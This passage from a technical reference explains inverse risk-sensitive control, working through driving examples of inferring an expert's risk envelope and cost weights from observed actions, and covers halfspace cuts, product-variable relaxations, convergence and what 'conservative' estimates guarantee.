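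2. For the next demonstration, solve the linear program to find τ′.
3. Remove every distribution whose expected cost at the observed action exceeds τ′.
4. Repeat for the remaining demonstrations.

The result is an outer approximation of P, a set guaranteed to contain P. The observer does not have to assume that the expert uses a particular risk measure, such as CVaR, or guess how many corners P has. To predict an action in a new state, the observer solves the expert's problem with the learned set in place of P.

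Seeing the driver in the same situation again would only repeat the first cut. To find the lower end of the envelope, the observer needs a situation in which the leader's braking gives the lower cost. Suppose the leader either brakes to turn off or continues over a bridge, where the driver must follow and pay a toll of 1. The costs are then (1 − u)² if the leader brakes and u² + 1 if it does not. The worst case now uses the lowest probability of braking, 0.1, and the driver leaves a gap of 0.1. The linear program gives τ′ = 0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.99, and the cut is q ≥ 0.1. Together, the two demonstrations recover the envelope exactly, provided the driver has the same envelope on both roads, as the method assumes.

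The slope condition left a single distribution in the case of two disturbances and one control, but with more disturbances it usually leaves several, and the bound can be loose. Suppose the leader may accelerate, keep its speed or brake, with costs of u², (u − 0.5)² and (1 − u)². A risk-neutral driver who assigns these events probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.3, at an expected cost of 0.11. One who assigned 0.7 to acceleration and 0.3 to braking would leave the same gap, at an expected cost of 0.21. The linear program returns the higher cost as the bound. After the cut, the learned set still contains distributions with a braking probability of almost 0.38, although the true value is 0.1.

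Majumdar and colleagues point out that after making some cuts, the observer can tighten the bound by restricting the linear program to the current learned set instead of all distributions. This is safe because v̄ lies in P, and P lies in the learned set.

Suppose the observer has already seen this driver on a road where accelerating and keeping speed both cost u², and braking costs (1 − u)². The driver left a gap of 0.1 there, which limits the probability of braking to 0.1. With this limit, the bound from the three-outcome road falls from 0.21 to 0.11, which is the driver's true risk.

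The tighter bound also improves predictions. With it, the observer predicts a gap of 0.3 on the three-outcome road, which matches the gap the driver has just left there. Without it, the demonstration on that road would remove nothing more, and the observer would predict 0.25.

### When the predicted actions converge

Singh and colleagues prove a convergence theorem under these conditions:

- The expert's actions are optimal, and there are infinitely many demonstrations. Their states are *dense* in a closed, bounded and convex region S, which means that they come arbitrarily close to every state in it.
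- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the action, so that its graph is curved like a bowl with no flat stretches, and it varies continuously with the state.
- The cost under each disturbance has bounded level sets, which means that the actions costing less than any given amount do not stretch to infinity.

Let P∞ be the set that remains after all the cuts. By the theorem, an expert with the envelope P∞ would choose the same action in every state in S as an expert with the true envelope P.

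Under this guarantee, the learned set P∞ can still differ from P. In the driving example, let the ideal gap when the leader brakes vary from 0.8 to 1 with the road, so that the cost of braking is (x − u)² for an ideal gap of x. The driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3 always leaves 0.3x, and every demonstration produces the same cut, q ≤ 0.3. The learned set therefore always remains 0 to 0.3, yet the observer predicts every gap correctly. The guarantee covers only the region S. On the road to the toll bridge, outside S, the observer would use a lowest braking probability of 0 and predict a gap of 0, when the driver would leave 0.1.

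The main step of the proof is that, once the observer has processed a demonstration, the learned set reproduces the demonstrated action. Let v′ be the distribution that solves the tightened linear program. It satisfies two conditions:

- The slope of its expected cost is zero at u\*, allowing for limits. Because the cost is convex, u\* therefore minimises the expected cost under v′.
- It belongs to the new learned set, and the cut removes every distribution with a higher expected cost at u\*. So v′ is the worst case for u\*.

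For any other action, the worst expected cost over the learned set is at least that action's expected cost under v′, which is at least the expected cost of u\* under v′. So no action is better than u\*, and by strict convexity no other action is equally good.

A later cut can spoil this match, for example if the observer sees the two roads above in the opposite order. This is one reason the demonstrations must be dense. The learned sets shrink towards P∞, and the best action changes continuously with both the state and the set. For any state in S, the observer can choose a sequence of demonstrations whose states approach it. The action matches at each of these demonstrations when it is processed, so it also matches in the limit.

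The proof uses the tightened linear program. With the original program, v′ may lie in a region that earlier cuts have removed, and the argument then fails, as in the false prediction of 0.25.

Without convexity, u\* may not be the best action under v′ even if the slope there is zero, and there may be several best actions. Singh and colleagues leave open when the predictions converge for such costs. The learned set still contains the true envelope, because the proof of this does not need convexity.

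### A test with a simulated expert

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated system with ten state variables, five controls and three disturbances. The next state was

x₁ = A(w)x₀ + B(w)u₀,

where the disturbance w determined the matrices A and B. The cost was quadratic in the controls and the next state. The true envelope was the smallest convex set containing a random sample of distributions, and the expert's starting states were also random. After about 20 demonstrations, the learned envelope was close to the true one.

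Singh and colleagues repeated the test and also measured how well the learned envelope predicted the expert's actions in 30 new demonstrations. The mean squared error was low after about ten demonstrations. The predicted actions probably converged sooner than the envelope because the observer can predict an action without knowing the parts of the envelope that do not affect it.

The test conditions were favourable to the method. The simulated expert followed the model exactly and made no errors, and the costs were strictly convex, as the theorem requires. The five controls also gave five slope conditions, while a distribution over three disturbances has only two free numbers. Unless several controls are at their limits, these conditions normally leave a single distribution. In that case τ′ equals the expert's true risk and each cut touches the envelope. An expert with one control and ten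 disturbances would reveal much less with each action.

### Choosing more informative demonstrations

Many demonstrations are redundant. In one run by Chen and colleagues with three disturbances, the demonstrations at steps 10 and 29 reduced the learned set, but those at steps 31 and 47 removed nothing. Because a robot is often the source of the disturbances a person faces, their remedy is to have the robot steer the person towards situations in which the next action is likely to be informative. For example, a robot driving the car in front can decide whether to brake.

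The direction of a cut depends only on the list of costs g(x\*, u\*), because the boundary consists of distributions with equal expected cost. The linear program determines only the boundary's position. In the two-outcome driving example, a cut has only two possible directions, limiting the braking probability either from above or from below. A cut in a new direction is more likely to remove distributions than one in a direction already used.

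For each disturbance j that the robot could cause, Chen and colleagues simulate the state that would follow and a range of actions that the expert might take there. They draw these actions uniformly from the permitted range, since they do not yet know how the expert would act. Each simulated action gives a direction d′ for the next cut, which they compare with the directions d_k of all earlier cuts that removed something:

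U(j) = −Σ_k E[cos(d_k, d′)].

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, so U(j) is high when disturbance j is likely to lead to a new direction. The robot then draws one disturbance to cause, with probabilities proportional to exp(U(j)). In one example, the probabilities at step 7 were 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. The robot drew the first disturbance, and the next demonstration removed a region that the run without active learning had not removed by step 47.

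Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on six random systems the same size as those in the earlier test. They ran each method 30 times per system, for 100 steps each time, and measured the errors on 200 separate state-action pairs. The original method often converged quickly, but redundant demonstrations slowed some runs. With active learning, the error fell faster on average and varied less between runs.

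Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence from people. They did not compare the two methods directly in their driving simulator because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions. Instead, they looked back at a single continuous session and found that their scheme would have favoured the disturbances that led to useful cuts.

Choosing the disturbances does not invalidate the cuts as long as the expert's envelope stays fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may revise their view of the risks as they watch what happens. Active learning could make this problem worse, because it changes how often each disturbance occurs. For example, a driver who sees the leader brake more often than before has good reason to expect more braking.

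### Learning from stated preferences

An observer can also ask people which of two uncertain losses they prefer. Li combines their answers with observed decisions to infer a convex risk function. Like the halfspace method, this approach does not assume a particular formula, but it finds a single function rather than a set. It picks the function closest to the observer's reference function, measured by the largest difference between the two over all possible losses.

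A search over all convex functions seems to involve infinitely many unknowns. Li proves that the observer needs to consider only a finite list of losses X₁, X₂, and so on, taken from the observed decisions, the preference questions and the reference function. For each loss Xⱼ on the list, the unknowns are its risk δⱼ and a slope yⱼ, which acts like the worst-case distribution at Xⱼ. The constraints are:

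- **Convexity:** yⱼ · (Xᵢ − Xⱼ) ≤ δᵢ − δⱼ for every pair of losses.
- **Preferences:** δᵢ ≤ δⱼ if the person prefers loss i to loss j.
- **Observed decisions:** if the person chose Xⱼ, no available alternative has a lower expected loss under yⱼ.

The last constraint serves the same purpose as the slope condition in the linear program. Both methods treat an observed choice as evidence that the choice is optimal under some worst-case distribution. The problem becomes a convex program, which a computer can solve efficiently if it can efficiently find the decision with the lowest expected loss.

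Preference questions can also produce halfspaces directly. Suppose the driver prefers a gamble that costs 1 if the leader brakes and 0 otherwise to a certain cost of 0.4. In the coherent model, the highest braking probability in the envelope is then at most 0.4. If the driver prefers a certain cost of 0.2 to the same gamble, that highest probability is at least 0.2. The halfspace method never provides this kind of lower limit on the size of the envelope.

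Li tested the approach on simulated investors choosing among five assets. The reference function weighted the average loss at 20 per cent and the average of the worst tenth of losses at 80 per cent. The investors used a different function, with an exponential penalty for large losses. Li inferred a risk function from each investor's portfolio, used it to choose a portfolio, and averaged the results over 5,000 experiments. The table gives the results for one intermediate level of risk aversion, measured by the investors' true risk function. Lower values are better, and the values are negative because the portfolios made gains.

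| Function used to choose the portfolio | Risk on the original data | Risk on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −9.34 | −8.77 |
| Inferred | −10.83 | −10.12 |
| True | −11.45 | −10.66 |

The inferred function closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the reference and the true function, even on new data. It made the investor's portfolio optimal but did not reproduce it exactly. A portfolio's loss is linear in the amounts invested, so several portfolios can be equally good. Strict convexity rules out such ties in the theorem by Singh and colleagues.

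Li's estimate can converge to the true risk function as the person answers more questions, if the true function is convex. With little data, the estimate stays close to the reference, which helps if the reference is reasonable. The halfspace method needs no reference and guarantees that its set contains the true envelope, but with little data that set may be very large.

### Inconsistent choices and recent methods

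Neither Li's method nor the halfspace method allows for mistakes. Suppose the driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3 means to leave a gap of 0.3 but leaves 0.25. The observer concludes that q ≤ 0.25 and permanently removes part of the true envelope. A slip to 0.35 does no harm, since it only gives q ≤ 0.35. Over many imprecise demonstrations, the smallest gap therefore determines the learned set, and more data can make the result worse. The observer may at least detect the mistake with the tightened linear program. If the driver's next gap is 0.3, no distribution in the learned set can explain it, and the program has no solution.

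Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work, including that of Majumdar and colleagues, for assuming that people always choose consistently. They ask people to choose between pairs of uncertain losses, such as two portfolios, and assume only that each answer is right with probability above one half. Each candidate risk measure weights the possible losses according to their rank, and the weights may be negative. The candidates include Value-at-Risk and measures of spread, which are not coherent.

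The observer starts with a finite list of K candidates and gives each the same probability. After each answer, the observer raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it by a fixed factor relative to the others, so a wrong answer makes the true candidate less probable but does not eliminate it. The observer usually then asks the question that best separates the two most probable candidates, but with a small probability ε asks one that separates two candidates picked at random.

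Liu and colleagues prove that, if the true measure is on the list, its probability approaches one exponentially fast in the number of questions m, at a rate of roughly exp(−cm), where

c = 2ε(2p − 1)κ / (K(K − 1)).

Here p is the lowest probability of a right answer, and κ controls how strongly each answer counts. The bound is much weaker than its exponential form suggests. With ten candidates, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.8, it guarantees nothing useful at 95 per cent confidence until about 200 million questions, because a slower-growing error term outweighs cm until then. The method should learn far faster than this, since the proof counts only the random questions that compare the true candidate with a given rival.

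The method tolerates mistakes, but the observer must choose the candidates beforehand. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing clearly different ones because similar candidates are hard to distinguish. Their measures are also law-invariant, so the questions must state the probabilities, and the method cannot represent the Ellsberg choices.

*Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) restricts the problem further. The observer picks a risk measure, such as the variance or CVaR, and estimates only the weight that an investor gives to risk relative to expected return. The estimate converges to the true weight as the observer sees more portfolios, if the investor follows the model exactly and market conditions vary enough to identify the weight. Estimating one number requires much less data than estimating a whole envelope, but it cannot correct a wrong choice of risk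 measure.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) instead fix the attitude to risk in each run, by default as CVaR at a level of 0.05. They treat the expert's reward as unknown and random, and infer its whole distribution from demonstrations.

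## Recovering behaviour when the cost function is also unknown

An observer who knows neither the expert's cost function nor the expert's attitude to risk must infer both from the same actions. Majumdar and colleagues proposed a method for this alongside their method for known costs, and Singh and colleagues added a way to separate the two unknowns afterwards. As before, the expert makes a single decision, and then one of L disturbances occurs.

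### Two unknowns multiplied together

The cost is now a weighted sum of H known features. Let φ_jh be the value of feature h if disturbance j occurs. The expected cost of an action under a distribution q is then the sum of

q(j) c(h) φ_jh

over all disturbances j and features h. Its slope has the same form, with the slope of each feature in place of its value. When the cost was known, the observer could compute every number that multiplied a probability. Now an unknown weight multiplies each probability, so the KKT conditions are no longer linear.

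In the driving example, let falling behind have the weight c₁ and a near-collision the weight c₂. The cost of a gap u is c₁u² if the leader drives on and c₂(1 − u)² if it brakes. If the driver leaves a gap of 0.3, the slope condition is

0.3 (1 − q) c₁ = 0.7 q c₂.

With equal weights, this gives a braking probability of 0.3, as before. A braking probability of 0.5 with a weight of 0.3 on near-collisions also satisfies the equation. Their midpoint, where the probability and the weight are both 0.4, does not, because the left side is 0.108 and the right side is 0.112. The solutions lie on a curve, but linear programming requires every point between two solutions to be a solution too.

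The observer can still require the weights to be non-negative, since a feature that the expert likes can enter with its sign reversed, and to sum to one, since positive homogeneity makes their scale arbitrary. The fixed sum also keeps the linear program well defined, because the program maximizes expected cost, which the observer could otherwise raise without limit by scaling up the weights.

If the observer does not know whether the expert likes or dislikes a feature, the list can include both the feature and its negative. However, negating a bowl-shaped (convex) feature makes it concave, so the guarantees that need convexity no longer apply.

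### Product variables

Majumdar and colleagues treat each product as a single new unknown,

z_jh = q(j) c(h).

The driving example has four of these *product variables*:

| | Falling behind | Near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Leader drives on | z₁₁ = (1 − q)c₁ | z₁₂ = (1 − q)c₂ |
| Leader brakes | z₂₁ = qc₁ | z₂₂ = qc₂ |

None of them is negative, and together they sum to one, because the probabilities and the weights each do. The expected cost and its slope are linear in z, so the observer can solve a linear program again:

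maximise the sum of z_jh φ_jh

over z_jh ≥ 0 and multipliers σ₊, σ₋ ≥ 0,

subject to the z_jh summing to one, and

(sum of z_jh × slope of φ_jh) + σ₊ − σ₋ = 0 for every component of the action.

The features and slopes are taken at the observed state and action. The observer keeps only the z for which the sum of z_jh φ_jh is at most the optimal value τ′.

This cut never removes the truth, for the same reason as with known costs. The proof there used a mixture v̄ of the expert's worst-case distributions. Multiplying v̄ by the true weights gives a z that satisfies all the constraints, and the rest of the proof applies to the products unchanged.

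The observer starts with every table of non-negative numbers that sum to one and makes one cut per demonstration. The remaining set, P_z, is an outer approximation of the expert's true products. To predict an action in a new state, the observer solves

min over u of max over z in P_z of the sum of z_jh φ_jh,

without first working out the weights or the probabilities.

The expert has a single set of weights and takes the worst case over probabilities only. In the observer's problem, different points in P_z can have different weights, so the observer predicts as if the expert were also guarding against being wrong about their own costs.

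### The condition that the program drops

In a table of true products, every row is the same list of weights, scaled by a probability. Such a table is a matrix of *rank one*. With two disturbances and two features, this means that

z₁₁ z₂₂ = z₁₂ z₂₁.

The condition again multiplies unknowns by each other, so the linear program leaves it out. The program therefore also allows tables that no probabilities and weights could produce, such as the one with z₁₁ = 0.7, z₂₂ = 0.3 and zeros elsewhere. A positive z₁₁ requires c₁ and 1 − q to be positive, and a positive z₂₂ requires c₂ and q to be positive, so z₁₂ and z₂₁ cannot be zero.

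Dropping a constraint from a maximisation (a *relaxation*) can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the cuts remain safe but may remove less.

Without the slope conditions, the relaxation would be exact. A linear quantity reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner of the starting set is a table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has rank one. *New finite relaxation hierarchies for concavo-convex, disjoint bilinear programs, and facial disjunctions* (2024) uses a related fact about programs in which two groups of unknowns have separate constraints and appear together only in the objective. Such a program is linear in the products of the two groups' coordinates. Here the slope conditions link the probabilities to the weights, so the maximum can lie between corners, at a table of higher rank.

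### A gap of 0.3, with and without the weights

The driving example has one feature for each outcome. Falling behind counts only if the leader drives on, and a near-collision counts only if the leader brakes, so z₁₂ and z₂₁ are always multiplied by zero.

If the observer knows that both weights are 0.5, a gap of 0.3 gives the cut q ≤ 0.3, as in the known-cost case. The weights halve every cost, so the bound is now 0.105.

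Now suppose that the observer does not know the weights:

1. The slope condition is 0.3z₁₁ = 0.7z₂₂.
2. The program maximises 0.09z₁₁ + 0.49z₂₂. Since z₁₂ and z₂₁ contribute nothing, it sets them to zero. The other two then sum to one, so z₁₁ = 0.7 and z₂₂ = 0.3.
3. The optimal value is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
4. The cut is 0.09z₁₁ + 0.49z₂₂ ≤ 0.21.
5. At equal weights, z₁₁ = 0.5(1 − q) and z₂₂ = 0.5q. The cut becomes 0.045 + 0.2q ≤ 0.21, or q ≤ 0.825.

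The bound has doubled from 0.105 to 0.21, and the highest braking probability left at equal weights has risen from 0.3 to 0.825.

A gap of 0.5 removes no tables. The slope condition is then z₁₁ = z₂₂, the maximum is 0.25, and the cut is 0.25(z₁₁ + z₂₂) ≤ 0.25, which every table satisfies. Knowing the weights were equal would not help, because both outcomes would then have the same cost. But if the observer knew the weights were 0.2 for falling behind and 0.8 for near-collisions, the same gap would limit the braking probability to 0.2.

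Most of the loss at equal weights comes from the relaxation rather than from not knowing the weights. This example is small enough to solve the program with the rank condition included, which lowers the maximum from 0.21 to about 0.110 for a gap of 0.3. The table shows the highest braking probability that each version allows at equal weights.

| Gap observed | Weights known | Weights unknown, rank one required | Weights unknown, rank condition dropped |
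|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.825 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | no limit |
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The relaxed cut also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the observer measures near-collisions in units ten times smaller. Costs that corresponded to equal weights now correspond to weights of 10/11 and 1/11. For the same driver and the same gap of 0.3, the limit at these costs falls from 0.825 to 0.57. With units ten times larger than the original, the cut removes nothing at these costs. When the observer knows the cost, the units make no difference. Every choice of units gives a valid cut, so an observer could compute several and keep them all.

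Even with a loose set, the observer correctly predicts a gap of 0.3 on the same road. On other roads, the looseness can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the leader brakes more gently on a second road, which halves the near-collision feature to 0.5(1 − u)². A driver with equal weights and a highest braking probability of 0.3 then leaves a gap of about 0.18. An observer who knows the weights predicts this gap, but an observer who doesn't know them predicts about 0.23.

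The second observer's prediction is too wide because P_z still includes a driver who cares only about near-collisions and expects the leader to brake with probability 3/7. Such a driver would have left the widest possible gap on the first road, so the observed gap of 0.3 is enough to rule this driver out. The cut does not do so because the driver's expected cost at that gap is exactly 0.21.

### Keeping the products

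Another option is to leave the products of unknowns in the equations and solve the harder program. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang et al., 2024) does this to infer how cautious a power grid operator is. The operator schedules generators as cheaply as possible while guarding against every distribution of forecast errors within a distance ε of past data. The observer knows the generating costs and the data, and infers ε. The KKT conditions multiply ε by other unknowns, and Li and colleagues solve the resulting program with a commercial solver.

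In 48 runs with simulated decisions on a model of New York's grid, they recovered ε correctly every time. Runs averaged about 400 seconds, and the slowest took 48 minutes. They suggest but do not test an extension to unknown generating costs, in which the observer starts from an estimate of the costs and is penalised for departing from it. The result would depend on the estimate and the size of the penalty, since different combinations of cost and caution can explain the same schedule. Using product variables requires no starting estimate.

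With very few features, the observer could try many sets of weights. For each set, the observer would run the method for known costs and reject the weights if the program had no solution. This respects the rank condition automatically. A grid with steps of 0.01 contains 5,151 sets of weights for three features, but more than four trillion for ten. The observer would also have to tolerate small errors, because the true weights would rarely lie exactly on the grid.

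If the expert sometimes acts without uncertainty, the observer can first learn the cost weights from those actions and then treat the cost as known. Majumdar and colleagues do this in their driving experiments. Chen and colleagues do the same, and warn that the results depend heavily on how well the first step recovers the cost.

Wu and colleagues also avoid the products, by fixing the attitude to risk. They use their risk measure as a practical substitute for an objective they cannot optimise directly, not as an estimate of the expert's own attitude. If the expert is more or less cautious than the measure implies, the inferred reward may reflect this difference in caution.

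### Separating the weights from the probabilities

The observer can predict actions without separating the weights from the probabilities. One reason Singh and colleagues give for separating them is to understand the expert and to predict behaviour when only the weights or only the probabilities change. For example, a driver who switches to a heavier car may have new costs but the same attitude to risk.

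The other reason is computation. Singh and colleagues predict an action by comparing the expected costs at all corners of P_z. With three disturbances and a known cost, 200 cuts leave a polygon with at most 203 corners. With three features of unknown weight, the set has eight dimensions, and 200 cuts could produce more than 70 million corners. The observer can avoid listing them by using linear programming duality to replace the inner maximum with a minimum over one multiplier per cut and one for the fixed sum. The prediction then becomes a single minimisation, which is convex if the features are convex in the action.

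To separate the two unknowns, the observer adds up the columns and rows of each table:

c(h) = z₁h + z₂h + … + z_Lh

q(j) = z_j1 + z_j2 + … + z_jH

The first equation holds because the probabilities sum to one, and the second because the weights do. Applying them to a corner of P_z gives one estimate of the weights and one distribution over the disturbances. The estimated risk envelope is the smallest convex set containing all these distributions. If P_z matches the true products exactly and every corner has rank one, all the corners give the same weights, and the estimated envelope is the true one.

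In practice P_z is usually larger than this, so Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the estimated weights cluster tightly and that each corner is close to a rank-one matrix.

The first check is stronger than they claim. P_z contains the true products, so the true products are a weighted average of its corners. Adding up columns preserves averages, so the true weights are the same weighted average of the estimated weights. If the estimates lie close together, the true weights must lie among them, provided the expert acts optimally and the feature list is complete. By the same argument, the estimated envelope contains the true one.

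The second check can mislead if the observer relies on it alone. After the driver's gap of 0.3, P_z has six corners:

| Non-zero entries | Weight on near-collisions | Probability of braking | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₁₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁₁ = 0.7, z₂₂ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| z₁₂ = 4/7, z₂₂ = 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1 |
| z₂₁ = 4/7, z₂₂ = 3/7 | 3/7 | 1 | 1 |

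Five of the six have rank one, but the estimates of both quantities range from 0 to 1. Rank one shows only that some driver could have this combination of weights and probabilities, not that the observed driver does.

More demonstrations would not narrow the estimated weights in this example. The second and third corners have an expected cost of zero in every situation, because their entries multiply features that are always zero. No cut can remove either corner, and the two put all their weight on opposite features.

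### The test with three features

Singh and colleagues tested the separation on the same kind of random system as before, but the cost was now a weighted sum of three randomly generated quadratic features. They drew the true weights at random between 0 and 1 and scaled them to sum to one.

After 200 demonstrations, the recovered envelope was close to the true one. The estimates of the first two weights clustered tightly near the true values, and these two weights determine the third. Singh and colleagues show these results in plots but do not report a numerical error or measure how well P_z predicts new actions.

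With a known cost, about 20 demonstrations were enough for a close envelope. That number is not strictly comparable with the 200 used when the cost was unknown, because Singh and colleagues do not say whether fewer would have worked. But there is good reason to expect slower learning when the cost is unknown. With a known cost, the system's five slope conditions normally determined the distribution. With an unknown cost, the nine product variables have eight free numbers, so the same five conditions leave at least three undetermined. The program then picks the highest expected cost among many candidates, so the cut is usually loose.

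### Whether the predictions still converge

Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees that the predicted actions eventually match the expert's, but only when the costs are known. Neither they nor Majumdar and colleagues prove a comparable result for unknown costs. The proof seems to extend to unknown costs under a stronger condition on the features, by the following argument, which is this reference's own.

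We can treat each pair of a disturbance and a feature as a single disturbance. There are L × H pairs, and the observer knows the cost φ_jh of each pair (j, h). A table z is then a probability distribution over the pairs. The expert's true products consist of every distribution in the envelope P multiplied by the same fixed weights, so they form a closed, convex set with flat sides, as P does. An expert with unknown weights therefore acts exactly like an expert with known costs φ_jh and this set as the risk envelope. The program for product variables is the original linear program for that second expert.

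The theorem then applies if its conditions hold for the pairs. The conditions on the demonstrations stay the same, and the observer must again use the tightened program, which here searches only the current P_z. The condition on the costs now applies to the features separately, so each one must be strictly convex in the action, vary continuously with the state and have bounded level sets under every disturbance.

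Under these conditions, the predicted actions in the limit match the expert's throughout the region. The proof does not need the rank condition, because false explanations can remain in the set as long as they do not change the predicted actions.

The condition on the features is stricter than the one for known costs, which requires only that the total cost under each disturbance be strictly convex. A charge proportional to fuel use is linear, so it fails. A penalty on steering alone also fails if the driver controls the accelerator too. A weighted sum of these and other features might be strictly convex, but P_z can contain tables that put all the weight on a feature that fails. Several actions may then be equally good, but the proof requires a single best one.

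The random quadratic features in the test probably meet this condition. The driving example does not, because two of its four pairs have a feature that is always zero. The argument still holds there if the driver gives some weight to both features and the envelope includes a braking probability strictly between 0 and 1. The true products then have a positive expected cost at every gap, so the worst case in P_z cannot lie entirely on the two zero pairs and must include u² or (1 − u)², both of which are strictly convex.

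The guarantee would again cover only the region the demonstrations come from. The wrong prediction of 0.23 occurred on a road with gentler braking than the observer had seen. After one demonstration on that road, the observer predicts the correct gap of about 0.18 there and still predicts 0.3 on the first road. The estimated weights still range from 0 to 1, so the observer can predict the driver correctly on both roads without learning how much the driver dislikes near-collisions.

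## What "conservative" means and what it does not guarantee

After one demonstration on the first road, the observer's set of braking probabilities runs from 0 to 0.3, while the driver's true envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Majumdar and colleagues call such an outer approximation conservative. Singh and colleagues use the word the same way when the cost is unknown, "in the sense that we are considering a larger risk envelope". Any error in the risk that the observer assigns to an action is therefore an overestimate, but the predicted action is not necessarily more cautious than the expert's.

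### Overstated risk

Let P be the expert's envelope and P_o a learned set that contains it. Let ρ(u) be the risk the expert assigns to an action u, and ρ_o(u) the risk computed with P_o.

1. Every distribution in P is also in P_o.
2. The highest expected cost of u over P_o is therefore at least the highest over P, so ρ_o(u) ≥ ρ(u).

The proof for unknown costs is the same:

1. The expert's true products all lie in the learned set P_z.
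2. The highest value of the sum of z_jh φ_jh over P_z is therefore at least its highest value over the true products, which is the expert's risk.

In the second case, the comparison holds when the cost weights are scaled to sum to one. Neither proof requires convex costs or many demonstrations, and both cover actions the expert has never taken.

The overstatement can be large even when the prediction is perfect. On the first road, the observer who did not know the cost weights correctly predicted a gap of 0.3 but computed a risk twice the driver's.

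An upper bound on risk is useful in itself. In Majumdar and Pavone's picture of an agency that demands a deposit from a robot's owner, a deposit computed from the learned set is never too small by the expert's standard. The bound also limits how bad the predicted action can be. Let u\* be the expert's action and û the one the observer predicts. Since û has the lowest learned risk,

ρ(û) ≤ ρ_o(û) ≤ ρ_o(u\*).

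By the expert's standard, û is therefore worse than u\* by at most as much as the observer overstates the risk of u\*.

Containment alone is a weak requirement. The set of all distributions contains every envelope, so it is a conservative estimate even for an observer who has no data.

### A higher risk and a smaller gap

A more cautious driver would presumably leave more room. On the road to the toll bridge, the observer predicts less room than the driver leaves.

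There, the driver pays a toll of 1 if the leader does not brake, so the expected cost at a braking probability of q is

u² + 1 − 2qu.

The worst case uses the lowest probability in the set, which is 0.1 for the driver and 0 for the observer.

| Gap | Driver's risk | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The observer never understates the risk, as the proof requires. But it overstates the risk by 0.2u, which is zero at a gap of 0 and increases with the gap. The driver leaves a gap of 0.1, while the observer predicts a gap of 0.

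The driver pays the toll whatever the gap, but the toll changes the prediction because it makes continuing the outcome with the higher cost. An observer guarding against that outcome gives no weight to the possibility that the leader brakes. A robot that copied the prediction would drive as close to the leader as it could. If the leader brakes one time in five, driving that close also has a higher expected cost, 1 compared with 0.97 at the driver's gap. By the driver's own standard, the loss is 0.01, within the limit of 0.02 given by the inequality above.

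Suppose there are two outcomes, and braking costs more than the alternative at every available gap, but by less as the gap widens. An observer whose set is too large then predicts a gap at least as wide as the driver's. The first road meets this condition if no gap above 0.5 is available. On the toll road, continuing costs 2u more, and this difference grows with the gap, so the observer can predict a gap that is too narrow but never one that is too wide.

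If the first road allows any gap from 0 to 1, the error can go either way there too. Before any demonstration, the observer predicts a gap of 0.5, which is too wide for the driver who would leave 0.3 and too narrow for the driver with an envelope of 0.7 to 0.9, who would leave 0.7.

The observer can recover the exact envelope from the driver's gap of 0.1 on the toll road, and then use it to find the correct risks and gaps on both roads.

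### How the observer can lose the true envelope

The guarantee holds only if the expert acts optimally and keeps the same attitude toward risk, the list of disturbances is complete, and the costs or features are correct. If any of these conditions fails, the observer may remove part of the true envelope and understate the risk.

If the driver leaves too narrow a gap by mistake, the observer permanently removes part of the true envelope and understates the risk. For example, after a mistaken gap of 0.2 on the first road, the observer puts the risk of that gap at 0.16, although the driver's own figure is 0.22. If the driver next leaves the intended gap of 0.3, the tightened program exposes the contradiction, but the observer still cannot tell which gap was the mistake.

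A change of attitude can do the same damage. Majumdar and colleagues warn that if an expert switches from risk-averse to risk-neutral midway, their method will still classify the expert as risk-averse, because it cannot undo a cut. In the driving example, the harm comes from the opposite change, when a driver becomes more careful and widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, because the observer has already removed the probabilities that explain the wider gap. A driver who relaxes from 0.3 to 0.2 adds the cut q ≤ 0.2, and the learned set still contains the new attitude.

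Disturbances missing from the observer's model are harder to notice. Suppose a risk-neutral driver expects the leader to brake normally with probability 0.1 and to make an emergency stop, which costs (2 − u)², with probability 0.1. The observer has not considered emergency stops. The driver leaves a gap of 0.3. The observer attributes this to ordinary braking, adds the cut q ≤ 0.3, and from then on predicts the gap correctly on this road. But the observer estimates the risk at 0.21, while the driver estimates it at 0.41.

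Majumdar and colleagues suspected something similar when a very cautious participant in their driving game fell back further than their model predicted. They suggested that the participant might be exaggerating how much the leader slows down, and that adding "spurious" disturbances, such as a lower speed for the leader, could help. Adding them is safe because the true envelope assigns zero probability to any disturbance the expert never considers.

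The repair makes the learned set less informative. With the emergency stop on the list, the bound after a gap of 0.3 rises from 0.21 to 0.51, which covers the driver's true risk of 0.41. But the cut only limits the probability of an emergency stop to 0.15. The probability of ordinary braking can be anything from 0 to 1, so the observer no longer learns anything about ordinary braking by itself.

An observer who assumes the wrong cost can also exclude the truth. Suppose near-collisions matter half as much to the driver as the observer assumes. The driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.3 then leaves a gap of about 0.18, and the observer removes every probability above 0.18. Treating the weights as unknown would avoid this mistake, because the true weights would be among the candidates, but it would not help if the list of features were incomplete.

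### When the set is too large

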